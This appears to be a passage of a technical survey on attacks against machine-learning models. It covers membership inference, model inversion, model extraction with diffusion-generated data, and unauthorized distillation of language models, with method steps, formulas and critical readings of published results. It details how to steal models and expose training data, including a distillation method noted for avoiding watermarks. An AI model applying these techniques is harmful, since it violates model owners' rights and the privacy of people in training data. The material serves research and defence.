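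All of these attacks rely on the target model behaving differently on its training examples than on new ones. When Google's service sorted the same customers into two classes instead of 100, the model was 99.9% accurate on its training data and 98.4% on new data, and the attack's precision was 50.5%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that attack success was strongly related to the ratio of the target's test error to its training error. Training methods that reduce this gap can therefore protect a model. In a separate test by Shokri and colleagues, a penalty on large weights raised a shopping model's accuracy from 66% to 72% and lowered the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%. Returning only the predicted class lowered the attack's accuracy to 66%, and would also remove the confidence values that the search needs.

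### Why the search suits tables

Even 600 yes/no features allow $2^{600}$ possible records, far too many to try. The search succeeds because each feature means something by itself, so changing a few can noticeably raise or lower the target's confidence. Since a single pixel carries almost no meaning, changing four of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image will rarely affect the target's output much, and changing hundreds at random mostly adds noise. Shokri and colleagues warned that the search may fail for high-resolution images and complex classification tasks.

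High confidence also does not guarantee a realistic image. The same paper includes images that model inversion produced from a CIFAR-10 classifier, and people could not recognise what the images showed. Shadow models trained on such images would probably behave differently from a target model trained on photographs.

Searching for long text is similarly difficult because replacing words at random almost never produces a fluent document, and a model that generates text has no single class probability for the attacker to raise. A pretrained generator such as Stable Diffusion or GPT-4 can supply realistic pictures or text without a search.

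### Why average accuracy misleads

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks that try to determine whether a person's data was used to train a model. The first determines this with certainty for 0.1% of people and guesses for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but only the first gives reliable information about anyone.

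They recommended reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags by mistake). The attacker can usually lower both rates by requiring a higher score before calling a record a member, or raise both by requiring a lower one.

Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, 100 of whom were in a medical training set. An attack with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 90 people who were in the set and 9,990 who were not, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. An attack with rates of 10% and 0.01% flags ten people who were in the set and about ten who were not, so about half of its flags are correct. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack would be 90% accurate and the second only 55%.

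Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack that treats examples with a low loss, or prediction error, as members. The attack was 60% accurate against a CIFAR-10 classifier, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. A model predicts some easy images well whether or not it trained on them.

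Their own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), allows for this by examining each record separately. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it. For each one, they take the confidence $p$ in the record's correct class and convert it to

$$\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which roughly follows a bell curve. They fit one curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not, then compare how well each explains the target's value, $\phi_{\text{obs}}$:

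$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each curve. A large $\Lambda$ indicates a member. With 256 shadow models, LiRA was 63.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.6% for the attack of Shokri and colleagues. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members and the older attack found 0.3%.

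Later work adopted this measure, and Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, call reporting the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate standard practice. The shopping attack wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members even with real shadow data, so we cannot tell from its published precision and recall how well synthetic shadow data would work at a false-positive rate as low as 1%.

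### Reference text for language models

Training hundreds of shadow models is rarely practical when the target is a large language model. Attackers often use a single reference model instead, which *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) defines as another language model trained on separate but similar text. If $m$ is a score such as the probability that a model assigns to a text $x$, the attacker calculates

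$$\Delta m(x)=m_{\text{target}}(x)-m_{\text{reference}}(x).$$

Both models give a common phrase a high probability, so the difference is small. If only the target model gives a text a high probability, that text was probably in its training data.

Reference text similar to a model's training data is hard to find when those data are private. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) showed that attacks using reference data are fragile when those data differ from the target model's training data. It proposed an alternative that needs no reference data. The attacker generates slightly altered versions of the candidate text and checks whether the target model assigns the original a higher probability.

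*Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes SPV-MIA, an attack on models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset. The attacker prompts the target model with short passages of public text, collects its continuations, and fine-tunes the original base model on them to produce a reference model. This reference model should pick up the subject and style of the private data without learning most of the individual records. The attacker also paraphrases the candidate text and compares how far its probability exceeds that of the paraphrases under each model.

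For SPV-MIA, generated text was almost as useful as real text from the training distribution. The attack worked about as well with 1,000 queries as with 10,000, and prompts from an unrelated subject reduced its performance by at most 3.6%. Across four models and three datasets, it found 46.9% of training-set members on average at a 1% false-positive rate. Besides generating text, the attacker must be able to see the target model's probabilities and fine-tune its base model.

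In a later test, reported in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) ran the published SPV-MIA code on GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The attack identified 17.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the 67.3% that Fu and colleagues had reported for the same model and dataset. This was not an exact replication, because the model was fine-tuned for three passes over the data instead of up to ten, but the result suggests that the original figures depend heavily on how the target was trained.

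Ilić and colleagues did better without generating any text. They used the unmodified base model as the reference and looked only at positions where the target's top prediction was wrong. Fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct token (a word or piece of a word) in members, even when another token still ranks higher. Their score divides the total upward change in log-probability at these positions by the total downward change. With it, they identified 66.3% of members in the same test. An attacker who can obtain the base model may therefore have little need for synthetic reference text.

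The type of fine-tuning mattered even more. On a set of news articles, the attack found 82.6% of members when training updated all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% when it used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack for interfaces that return text without probabilities. The attacker gives the target model the beginning of a candidate text, generates several continuations and measures how many word sequences they share with the real ending. The attack was less effective on newer models such as GPT-4o than on older ones.

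### Do these attacks beat chance in a fair test?

Fine-tuned models can reveal which texts were in their training data (members) even when the non-members come from the same dataset, as in the tests by Ilić and colleagues. For pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, many early successes came from unfair tests. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that other researchers trained a classifier on word counts alone, without access to the language model. The classifier identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate because the two groups of articles differed in wording.

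Wang and colleagues avoided this by using models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so text used before that point should not differ systematically from text scheduled for later. Classifiers given only the text did no better than chance. Six published attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models, also did no better than chance at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

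*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat stronger signal in OLMo 2, an open model whose full training data are public. The researchers matched members and non-members on wording, and on date and quality where possible, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text, which accounts for much of the difference between training stages. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than the best attack's advantage over chance.

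Better reference data would probably not change this much. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA with 128 reference models per attack, all trained on real text from the same collection as the target's, a setup few attackers could match. LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 against models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters that had seen each text once. Repetition made the attack easier, with AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a smaller model saw half as much text twice.

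## Generating inputs with pretrained generative models

An attacker can prompt an existing generative model for examples instead of training a generator during the attack. Someone copying an animal classifier can prompt an image model for pictures of frogs, and someone copying a news classifier can prompt a language model for articles about sport. They only need to know the classes, which providers usually publish.

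Most image models used in these attacks are diffusion models. Their developers add noise to real pictures in small steps until only noise remains, and train a neural network to undo each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, following a text description called a prompt.

The attacker also no longer has to estimate gradients from tiny pixel changes, which ordinary image formats can erase. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran DFME against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 million queries and reached 87.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.4% when they rounded the pixel values as a normal image file does, and to 23.7% when they also used hard labels.

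### Building a dataset from class names

In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used generated data for model extraction, membership inference and model inversion. Their attacker knows the target's classes and sees its confidence vectors, but has no real examples and does not know its architecture. They argue that large generative models have probably learned from data similar to the target's training data, because developers train them on so much material. The attacker builds the dataset in three steps.

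The attacker first generates examples of each class. Ye and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL for pictures and GPT-4 for text, with short prompts containing the class name. The attacker then sends each example to the target and discards any that the target does not assign to the intended class.

The second step adds less typical examples, because generated pictures tend to show their subject more clearly than real ones. The attacker takes a generated picture, makes several noisy copies and has the target classify them. If every copy stays in the original class, the attacker keeps them all and tries again with more noise. Suppose the attacker makes 20 copies of a frog picture at each noise level, and the target labels them all "frog" at 0.1 and 0.2 but labels one "cat" at 0.3. The attacker keeps the first 40 copies, discards the last 20 and stops. The saved copies range from a clear frog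 to one near the boundary with another class.

This procedure wastes some information. The discarded "cat" answer shows where the target's output changes, and the attacker has already used a query to get it. Ye and colleagues note that discarding examples the target misclassifies still leaves a trace of its mistakes in the dataset. But training on those examples with the target's own labels, as Zhuang and colleagues did, should give the surrogate more information.

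The third step, inter-class filtering, removes outliers. The attacker averages the target's confidence vectors for each class, then measures how far the vectors of every other class lie from that average. They remove any example whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the mean for its class.

Suppose a target has three classes, and its average output for the frog pictures is 0.95 for frog, 0.03 for cat and 0.02 for dog. The cat pictures lie an average of 1.25 from this point, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the attacker removes any cat picture closer than 0.95, which is three standard deviations below the average. A cat picture that the target rates 0.50 cat, 0.45 frog and 0.05 dog is only 0.69 away, so the attacker removes it. The filter can therefore remove the same kind of borderline picture that the second step adds. With hard labels, it would remove nothing,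 because every picture in a class would have the same output.

### How good the copies are

Ye and colleagues compared their surrogates with two others. They trained one on the target's real training set, using the target's architecture, and the other on random pixels or random words that the target had labelled. The datasets include photographs of skin lesions (SkinCancer), BBC news items in five classes, and positive and negative film reviews from IMDB.

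| Dataset | Target accuracy | Copy from generated data | Copy from real training set | Copy from random inputs | Agreement, generated data | Agreement, real training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 60.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.4% |
| SkinCancer | 92.3% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| BBC News | 95.5% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 74.8% | 87.7% | 91.6% |
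| IMDB | 86.7% | 80.6% | 85.5% | 62.4% | 86.7% | 88.6% |

On every dataset, copies trained on generated data came within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of copies trained on real data. On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on generated data was 6.1 points less accurate than the target, while the copy trained on the real training set was 3.4 points less accurate. The two copies differed by 2.7 points in accuracy, but by 5.7 points in how often they agreed with the target. Generated data therefore seem better suited to stealing a classifier's function than to predicting its individual mistakes.

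In a separate set of runs, removing the noisy copies lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.6% to 67.2%. It fell by 8.5 points on SkinCancer, 7.8 on BBC News, 5.1 on IMDB and 2.2 on MNIST.

Accuracy rose with the number of generated examples, but by less with each increase. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 71.5% accuracy with 150 pictures per class, 77.2% with 200, 80.6% with 250 and 82.3% with 300. For BBC News, going from 150 to 200 articles per class added 5.3 points, while going from 250 to 300 added 0.2. According to the appendix, the main CIFAR-10 result of 82.6% also used 250 pictures per class. That is two points above the 80.6% reported here, so small differences between these results may not mean much.

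The choice of generator mattered little. Open-journey, another image model, produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 81.8% accuracy, and Google's Gemini produced an IMDB copy with 80.2%. When the researchers used software to write more elaborate prompts for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.6%, slightly lower than with their own short prompts.

### Queries and computing time

For CIFAR-10, the attacker generated 250 pictures and added 6,000 noisy copies per class. The target has to label each one, so the attack needed at least 62,500 queries, not counting discarded pictures. Truong and colleagues used 320 times as many queries to reach 88.1% accuracy, although against a different and more accurate target. The same calculation gives 11,000 queries for SkinCancer and 2,200 for IMDB. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reduction.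 Across seven image benchmarks, its method used about a hundredth as many queries as earlier methods, and 98.68% of its adversarial attacks on the target succeeded.

Generating the 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures took Ye and colleagues about 10 hours on a TPU v5e, a Google AI chip. Adding 3,000 noisy copies took about 10 minutes, and filtering them took two minutes. The image model was free, and the language model required a $20 monthly subscription.

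An independent test of class-name prompts gave much worse results. Zhuang and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 pictures this way with an older version of Stable Diffusion and sent 500 per class to a target that returned hard labels. Their copy reached 27.4% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for real training images with the same budget. Ye and colleagues reached 67.2% with about half as many pictures and no noisy copies. The studies differed in their generators, training methods and handling of misclassified pictures, so it is unclear which caused the gap. An attacker who has only class names may therefore not reach the higher figure.

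### A dataset the generator had not seen

The generative models may have been trained on CIFAR-10 and the other public datasets. If so, a generator could partly reproduce them, which would make the attack look more effective than it would be against a private dataset. Ye and colleagues therefore made a new dataset, PET, from the frames of ten videos. They filmed four cat videos themselves and downloaded three videos each of dogs and birds from YouTube.

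The PET copy reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% agreement with the target, so reproducing known pictures is unlikely to explain all of the attack's success. However, cats, dogs and birds are among the most common subjects in online pictures, so PET tests the generator on new pictures of familiar things. It gives little indication of how well the attack would work on X-rays or factory parts. Ye and colleagues also did not compare this result with the attack that trains on real data, because they found PET too small for that attack.

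### Membership inference with generated data

For membership inference, the attacker uses the surrogate as a single shadow model, with its generated training examples as members and held-out generated examples as non-members. In each table cell, the first figure comes from generated data and the second from the target's real data. The last column covers model inversion.

| Dataset | Membership inference AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | Reconstructions the target put in the right class |
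|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 / 0.51 | 1.1% / 1.3% | 91.2% / 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 3.2% / 3.5% | 60.8% / 67.1% |
| SkinCancer | 0.56 / 0.61 | 4.9% / 5.6% | 78.1% / 79.6% |
| BBC News | 0.55 / 0.61 | 4.4% / 5.2% | 60.6% / 63.5% |
| IMDB | 0.56 / 0.67 | 3.6% / 5.2% | 61.7% / 60.8% |

On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, where the attack with real data worked best, the attack with generated data was clearly weaker. Its advantage over guessing on CIFAR-10 was less than a quarter as large. Ye and colleagues call the results with generated and real data comparable, which is true of MNIST, where neither attack did much better than guessing. The true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate are closer, but they are low for both attacks.

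The paper also reports accuracies of 62.7% to 72.6%, but the highest, on CIFAR-10, was probably measured on unequal numbers of members and non-members. With equal numbers, yes/no answers that are right 72.6% of the time would alone have an AUC of about 0.73, but the reported AUC was 0.54. The results without the noisy copies also suggest unequal groups, because accuracy dropped to 33.6% while the AUC only dropped to 0.49.

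More shadow models made the attack much stronger. With 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose to 0.74 and the attack found 24.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it found 2.7%, up from 0.4% with one shadow model. LiRA found 8.4% at that rate with 256 shadow models trained on real data, although against a different target. Ye and colleagues did not repeat their attack using real data with 256 shadow models, so we don't know how much of the real data's advantage would remain.

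### Reconstructing inputs

For model inversion, the attacker sends each generated example to the target model and trains an inversion network to reconstruct the example from the confidence vector the target returns. Given the confidence vector for an unknown input, the trained network then estimates that input.

Ye and colleagues checked whether the target put each reconstruction in the same class as the original. As the table shows, generated data did almost as well as real data and much better than random inputs, which scored 28.5% on CIFAR-10 and 51.2% on SkinCancer. The mean squared pixel error on CIFAR-10 was also close, at 0.316 with generated data and 0.283 with real data, compared with 0.572 with random inputs.

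A reconstruction can be in the right class without showing what was in the original image. Ten probabilities cannot specify the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the network must fill in most of the detail from its own training data. With hard labels, the attacker picks a random generated example of the class. Because the attacker already had that image, it reveals almost nothing about the target's training data beyond the class name.

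### Does filtering bring the data closer to real data?

Ye and colleagues present a proof that inter-class filtering reduces distribution shift. They measure the shift with the KL divergence, whose continuous form is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,dx,$$

where $P(x)$ is the density of the real training data at an input $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the density of the generated data. Let $R$ be the region that the filter removes, and $r$ the share of generated data in it. After filtering, the density $Q'(x)$ is zero inside $R$ and $Q(x)/(1-r)$ everywhere else.

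The proof treats the two regions separately. Outside $R$, the remaining examples make up a larger share of the dataset, which lowers the divergence as claimed. Inside $R$, the proof leaves out the term for the filtered data and keeps only the one for the original data,

$$\int_R P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,dx.$$

It then drops this term because a KL divergence is never negative. But that is only guaranteed for the integral over all inputs, and part of the integral can be negative. If $R$ contains 1% of the real data and 3% of the generated data, both spread evenly, the term is $0.01\ln(0.01/0.03)\approx-0.011$.

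The missing term causes a bigger problem, because it divides by $Q'(x)$, which is zero inside $R$. With that term restored, the reduction in divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q')=\begin{cases}-\log(1-r) & \text{if } R \text{ contains no real data}\\ -\infty & \text{if it contains any.}\end{cases}$$

Filtering out 1% of the examples lowers the divergence by about 0.01 in the first case and makes it infinite in the second. The second case is more realistic, since real photographs include unclear ones that the target classifies with low confidence, and the filter tends to remove such examples.

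The filter could still be useful in practice. An infinite KL divergence only means that the generated data lack something found in the real data, and a surrogate can often classify inputs unlike any it has seen. But Ye and colleagues did not report an attack without the filter, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Their plots of the CIFAR-10 data show better separated classes after filtering, but removing borderline examples would have this effect whether or not the remaining images looked more like real photographs. The experiments therefore support the procedure as a whole and the noisy copies in particular, but provide little evidence that the filter helps.

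### Prompts written by a language model

A company can build a classifier by downloading a public pretrained model and adapting it with LoRA instead of training one from scratch. An attacker can also download a public model, and then only has to copy the adaptation. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *StolenLoRA* on classifiers of birds, everyday objects, indoor scenes, food and flowers.

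An image generator tends to produce similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. StolenLoRA therefore has a language model, GPT-4o mini, write many descriptions of each class that vary the subject, background, angle, lighting and style. A fast version of Stable Diffusion makes one picture from each description. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker sends all the pictures to the target model and trains a surrogate on its answers.

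A second version saves queries by using the class in the prompt as a provisional label. The attacker first trains a surrogate on ten pictures per class without querying the target. In each later round, they generate 1.5 times as many pictures as they plan to send to the target. If the surrogate assigns a picture to the prompt's class with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps that label and does not query the target. Of the rest, they send the target those the surrogate is least confident about.

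Some provisional labels will be wrong, because the generator does not always draw what the prompt describes. During training, the attacker therefore adjusts each label $q$ towards the surrogate's current prediction $p$:

$$q \leftarrow \mu q+(1-\mu)p$$

Here $\mu$ controls how slowly the labels change.

The table shows accuracy with 10,000 queries. The web-photo columns give the best of three attacks that selected pictures from a collection of 3 million captioned photographs. The StolenLoRA columns are for the version with selective querying.

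| Subject | Target | Same public model, web photos | Same public model, StolenLoRA | Different public model, web photos | Different public model, StolenLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 classes | 88.09% | 72.33% | 73.23% | 17.55% | 50.14% |
| Objects, 256 classes | 94.47% | 86.92% | 89.30% | 48.17% | 65.01% |
| Indoor scenes, 67 classes | 85.52% | 81.43% | 82.61% | 55.85% | 65.07% |
| Food, 101 classes | 91.07% | 82.53% | 80.57% | 40.58% | 44.53% |
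| Flowers, 102 classes | 98.66% | 80.67% | 87.46% | 48.28% | 61.16% |

When the attacker started from the same public model as the target, web photographs worked nearly as well as generated pictures, and better for food. Much of the copy's ability apparently came from the shared model. Generated pictures had a larger advantage when the public models differed, especially for birds. The copy's accuracy was 96.60% of the target's for indoor scenes with the same public model, but at most 76.09% with different ones. The abstract, however, reports a success rate of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with different public models.

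Selective querying raised accuracy on all five subjects when the models differed, by 1.4 to 13.3 percentage points. With the same model, it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on birds and 6.3 on flowers. Having a language model write the prompts helped more consistently in the two subjects tested. Removing this step lowered the simpler version's accuracy on indoor scenes from 59.18% to 47.09% with different models, and from 82.38% to 74.70% with the same one. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the more capable GPT-4o raised its accuracy on indoor scenes with different models from 59.18% to 63.58%.

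With hard labels, the simpler version's accuracy on birds fell from 75.35% to 67.00% when the attacker had the same public model, but its accuracy on everyday objects rose from 51.75% to 56.69% when the models were different. Wang and colleagues suggest that hard labels may have kept the surrogate from fitting the generated pictures too closely.

### Subjects that generators know poorly

A class name may not describe how the target's images look. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, has classes such as "river" and "highway", and an image model given only those words produces ordinary photographs. Stealix starts from one real image per class and searches for better prompts. The attacker generates ten images from each prompt and measures the share that the target assigns to the intended class. They then combine and alter the sets of images behind the most successful prompts and use the results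 to make new prompts. These sets include images that the target put in another class, which serve as examples of what to avoid.

With 500 queries per class and hard labels, Stealix reached 65.9% accuracy on EuroSAT, compared with 51.2% for class-name prompts. The target model had 98.2% accuracy, and a copy trained on real images with the same budget reached 95.6%. Stealix took 6.3 hours on one graphics processor, about twice as long as class-name prompts.

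Better prompts cannot supply knowledge that the generator lacks. Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a classifier that was 91.2% accurate at distinguishing tumours from healthy tissue in microscope images. Class-name prompts produced a copy with 61.8% accuracy and Stealix produced one with 62.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Real training images with the same budget gave 76.3%. On eye scans graded for diabetic damage, the image model had trouble producing anything that looked like a retina. The copy still reached 58.0%, close to the target's 61.7%, but a copy made by querying the target with unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs reached 56.1%.

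The skin lesion results of Ye and colleagues are poor evidence that the generator had learned the appearance of skin cancer. Their copied model reached 90.1% accuracy, an apparent exception, with the noisy copies included. Without them, generated pictures gave 81.6%, slightly less than the 82.3% from random pixels.

Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, cite medical and industrial imaging as reasons to avoid depending on public photographs, but they tested their attack on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, which leaves open whether it works on medical or industrial images. The attack searches Stable Diffusion's latent space for images that leave the target model uncertain between classes. With 2,000 queries and hard labels, they report 52.1% agreement on SVHN, compared with 35.6% for DFME. With 100,000 queries, DFME did better on three of the five datasets.

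These comparisons are doubtful. The paper reports 85.2% agreement for DFME on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries, whereas Zhuang and colleagues got only 23.7% accuracy with DFME after 20 million. The DiMEx search is also supposed to maximise uncertainty, which hard labels do not include.

In medical imaging, recent work has used diffusion models to alter images so that a classifier mislabels them, which is a different task from copying the classifier. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes even that research as "relatively underexplored".

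## Training a copy of a language model on its answers

An attacker copying an image classifier has to find or generate images for it to label. A language model can write both the questions and the answers, so an attacker copying a language model needs little more than a short list of example tasks and a pretrained model to train further. This method is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, the attacker distils someone else's model without authorization, so the teacher is the target and the student is the surrogate.

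### From seed tasks to a training set

Many published pipelines follow *Self-Instruct* (2022), in which Yizhong Wang and co-authors had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write its own training data. GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so this was not an attack. The researchers began with 175 seed tasks written by people, each with an instruction and one worked example.

In each round, a program prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions, six from the seed tasks and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then a matching input, because otherwise it tended to write inputs that all had the same label.

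A filter removed near-copies by comparing each new instruction with those already in the pool using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It discarded the new instruction if any score reached 0.7. It also removed tasks about pictures or graphs, which GPT-3 could not handle. The pool grew to about 52,000 instructions, or 300 for every seed task, with about 82,000 examples.

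In a sample of 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks by 33 percentage points, to about the level of an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with instructions and answers from people.

In March 2023, Rohan Taori and co-authors at Stanford used the same approach to train a different model. They gave the 175 seed tasks to text-davinci-003, a more capable OpenAI model, and collected 52,000 instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and named the result Alpaca. The project cost less than $600. Five of the authors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. OpenAI's terms prohibited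 using its outputs to develop competing models, and the Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research.

Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. The surrogate reads a prompt $x_i$ and the beginning of the target's answer $y_i$, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training reduces

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\log P_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<j}),$$

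where $\theta$ stands for the surrogate's weights, $N_i$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $y_{i,<j}$ is the part of the answer before token $j$. Suppose the target answers a question with "Paris" and a full stop, and the surrogate gives those two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is $-\ln 0.5-\ln 0.8\approx 0.92$. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.16.

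Each token therefore works like a hard label. The attacker sees which token the target produced but usually not how likely the alternatives were. A long answer partly makes up for this missing information because it contains hundreds of these labels.

### Answers, reasoning and judgments

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 account of the company's defences, notes that a student can learn from a teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgments about which answers are better and why.

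The answer to "If three pens cost £2, what do 12 pens cost?" is £8, which is only two or three tokens long. A surrogate trained on this answer alone could reduce the loss by memorising the number. A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, might state that 12 pens make four groups of three, and that four groups at £2 each cost £8. When the surrogate is trained on the trace, the loss covers every step, so it also learns a procedure that works for other numbers. Long traces may also include checks and corrections that the final answer leaves out.

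Unlike an answer from the target, a judgment can concern the surrogate's own output. For example, the surrogate might write £8 on one attempt and £24 on another, and the target picks the first. That choice carries at most one bit of information, much less than a full answer, but it addresses a mistake the surrogate actually makes. The attacker can use such judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning, which has a model try tasks and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If a program can check the answers to the problems, the attacker needs only a supply of problems and not the target's judgment.

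The student's abilities also depend partly on how many outputs the attacker can obtain and how much computing power is available for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Copies that learned style more than ability

Alpaca scored about even with text-davinci-003, which suggested that a small model could cheaply match a much larger one. Arnav Gudibande and co-authors tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT.

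Paid raters judged about 70% of the copies' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But standard benchmarks showed that the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. Collecting more imitation data made little difference, while starting from a larger pretrained model helped considerably. The researchers concluded that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident and well-organised style but were less factually accurate. People who judge answers by reading them, as the Alpaca team did, can easily miss this lower accuracy.

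Copying a narrow skill worked better. When the researchers trained copies on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions resembling those in one benchmark, the copies came much closer to ChatGPT on that benchmark. The results suggest that a broad sample of conversations is not enough to copy everything a model can do, but an attacker who wants only one skill could still succeed.

### Why plain imitation fits aligned models badly

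Another possible reason for weak copies is the training method. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that next-token training is a poor match for chat models, because developers finish these models with a different kind of training. The developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a reward model $R$ to predict the choices. They then adjust the language model to maximise

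$$\mathbb E\big[R(x,\hat y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big[P_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{init}}(\hat y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is an answer that the model writes to prompt $x$. The second term is a KL divergence that keeps the model close to its starting point, $P_{\text{init}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

Alignment moves a language model's probability from worse answers to better ones. An attacker who records only the target's final answer sees the better answer and never learns which answers the target avoids. Next-token training raises the probability of the recorded answer, and other answers become less likely only because probabilities add up to one. With few examples, the attacker's surrogate model may fit the recorded answers closely but do badly on other prompts, a problem that Liang and colleagues call preference overfitting.

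Their alternative, LoRD, compares two answers that the surrogate itself writes to each prompt. As training continues, the attacker checks which answer's probability has risen more relative to its earlier value. If learning from the target's answer doubles the probability of one and leaves the other unchanged, the first is probably closer to what the target would write. It becomes the positive example $y^+$, even if the other is still more likely overall, and the other becomes the negative example $y^-$. Early in training, when both of the surrogate's answers may be poor, the target's answer $y_{\text{vic}}$ replaces $y^+$.

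The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_x\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}+\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_\theta(y_{\text{vic}}\mid x)}\right)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 and clip limits the size of the second term. The first term makes the surrogate prefer its better answer to its worse one. The second ties it to the target, because without it the surrogate would soon be rewarding itself with no outside information. Because the surrogate learns largely from its own wording, it is also less likely to inherit a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that could identify the source of the text.

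Liang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a 175-billion-parameter commercial one within a given domain. The copy performed about as well as the target on tasks such as turning tables into text, and 0 to 3 percentage points worse on translation and question answering, which require outside knowledge. As in the work of Gudibande and co-authors, copying succeeded on selected tasks rather than reproducing the whole model.

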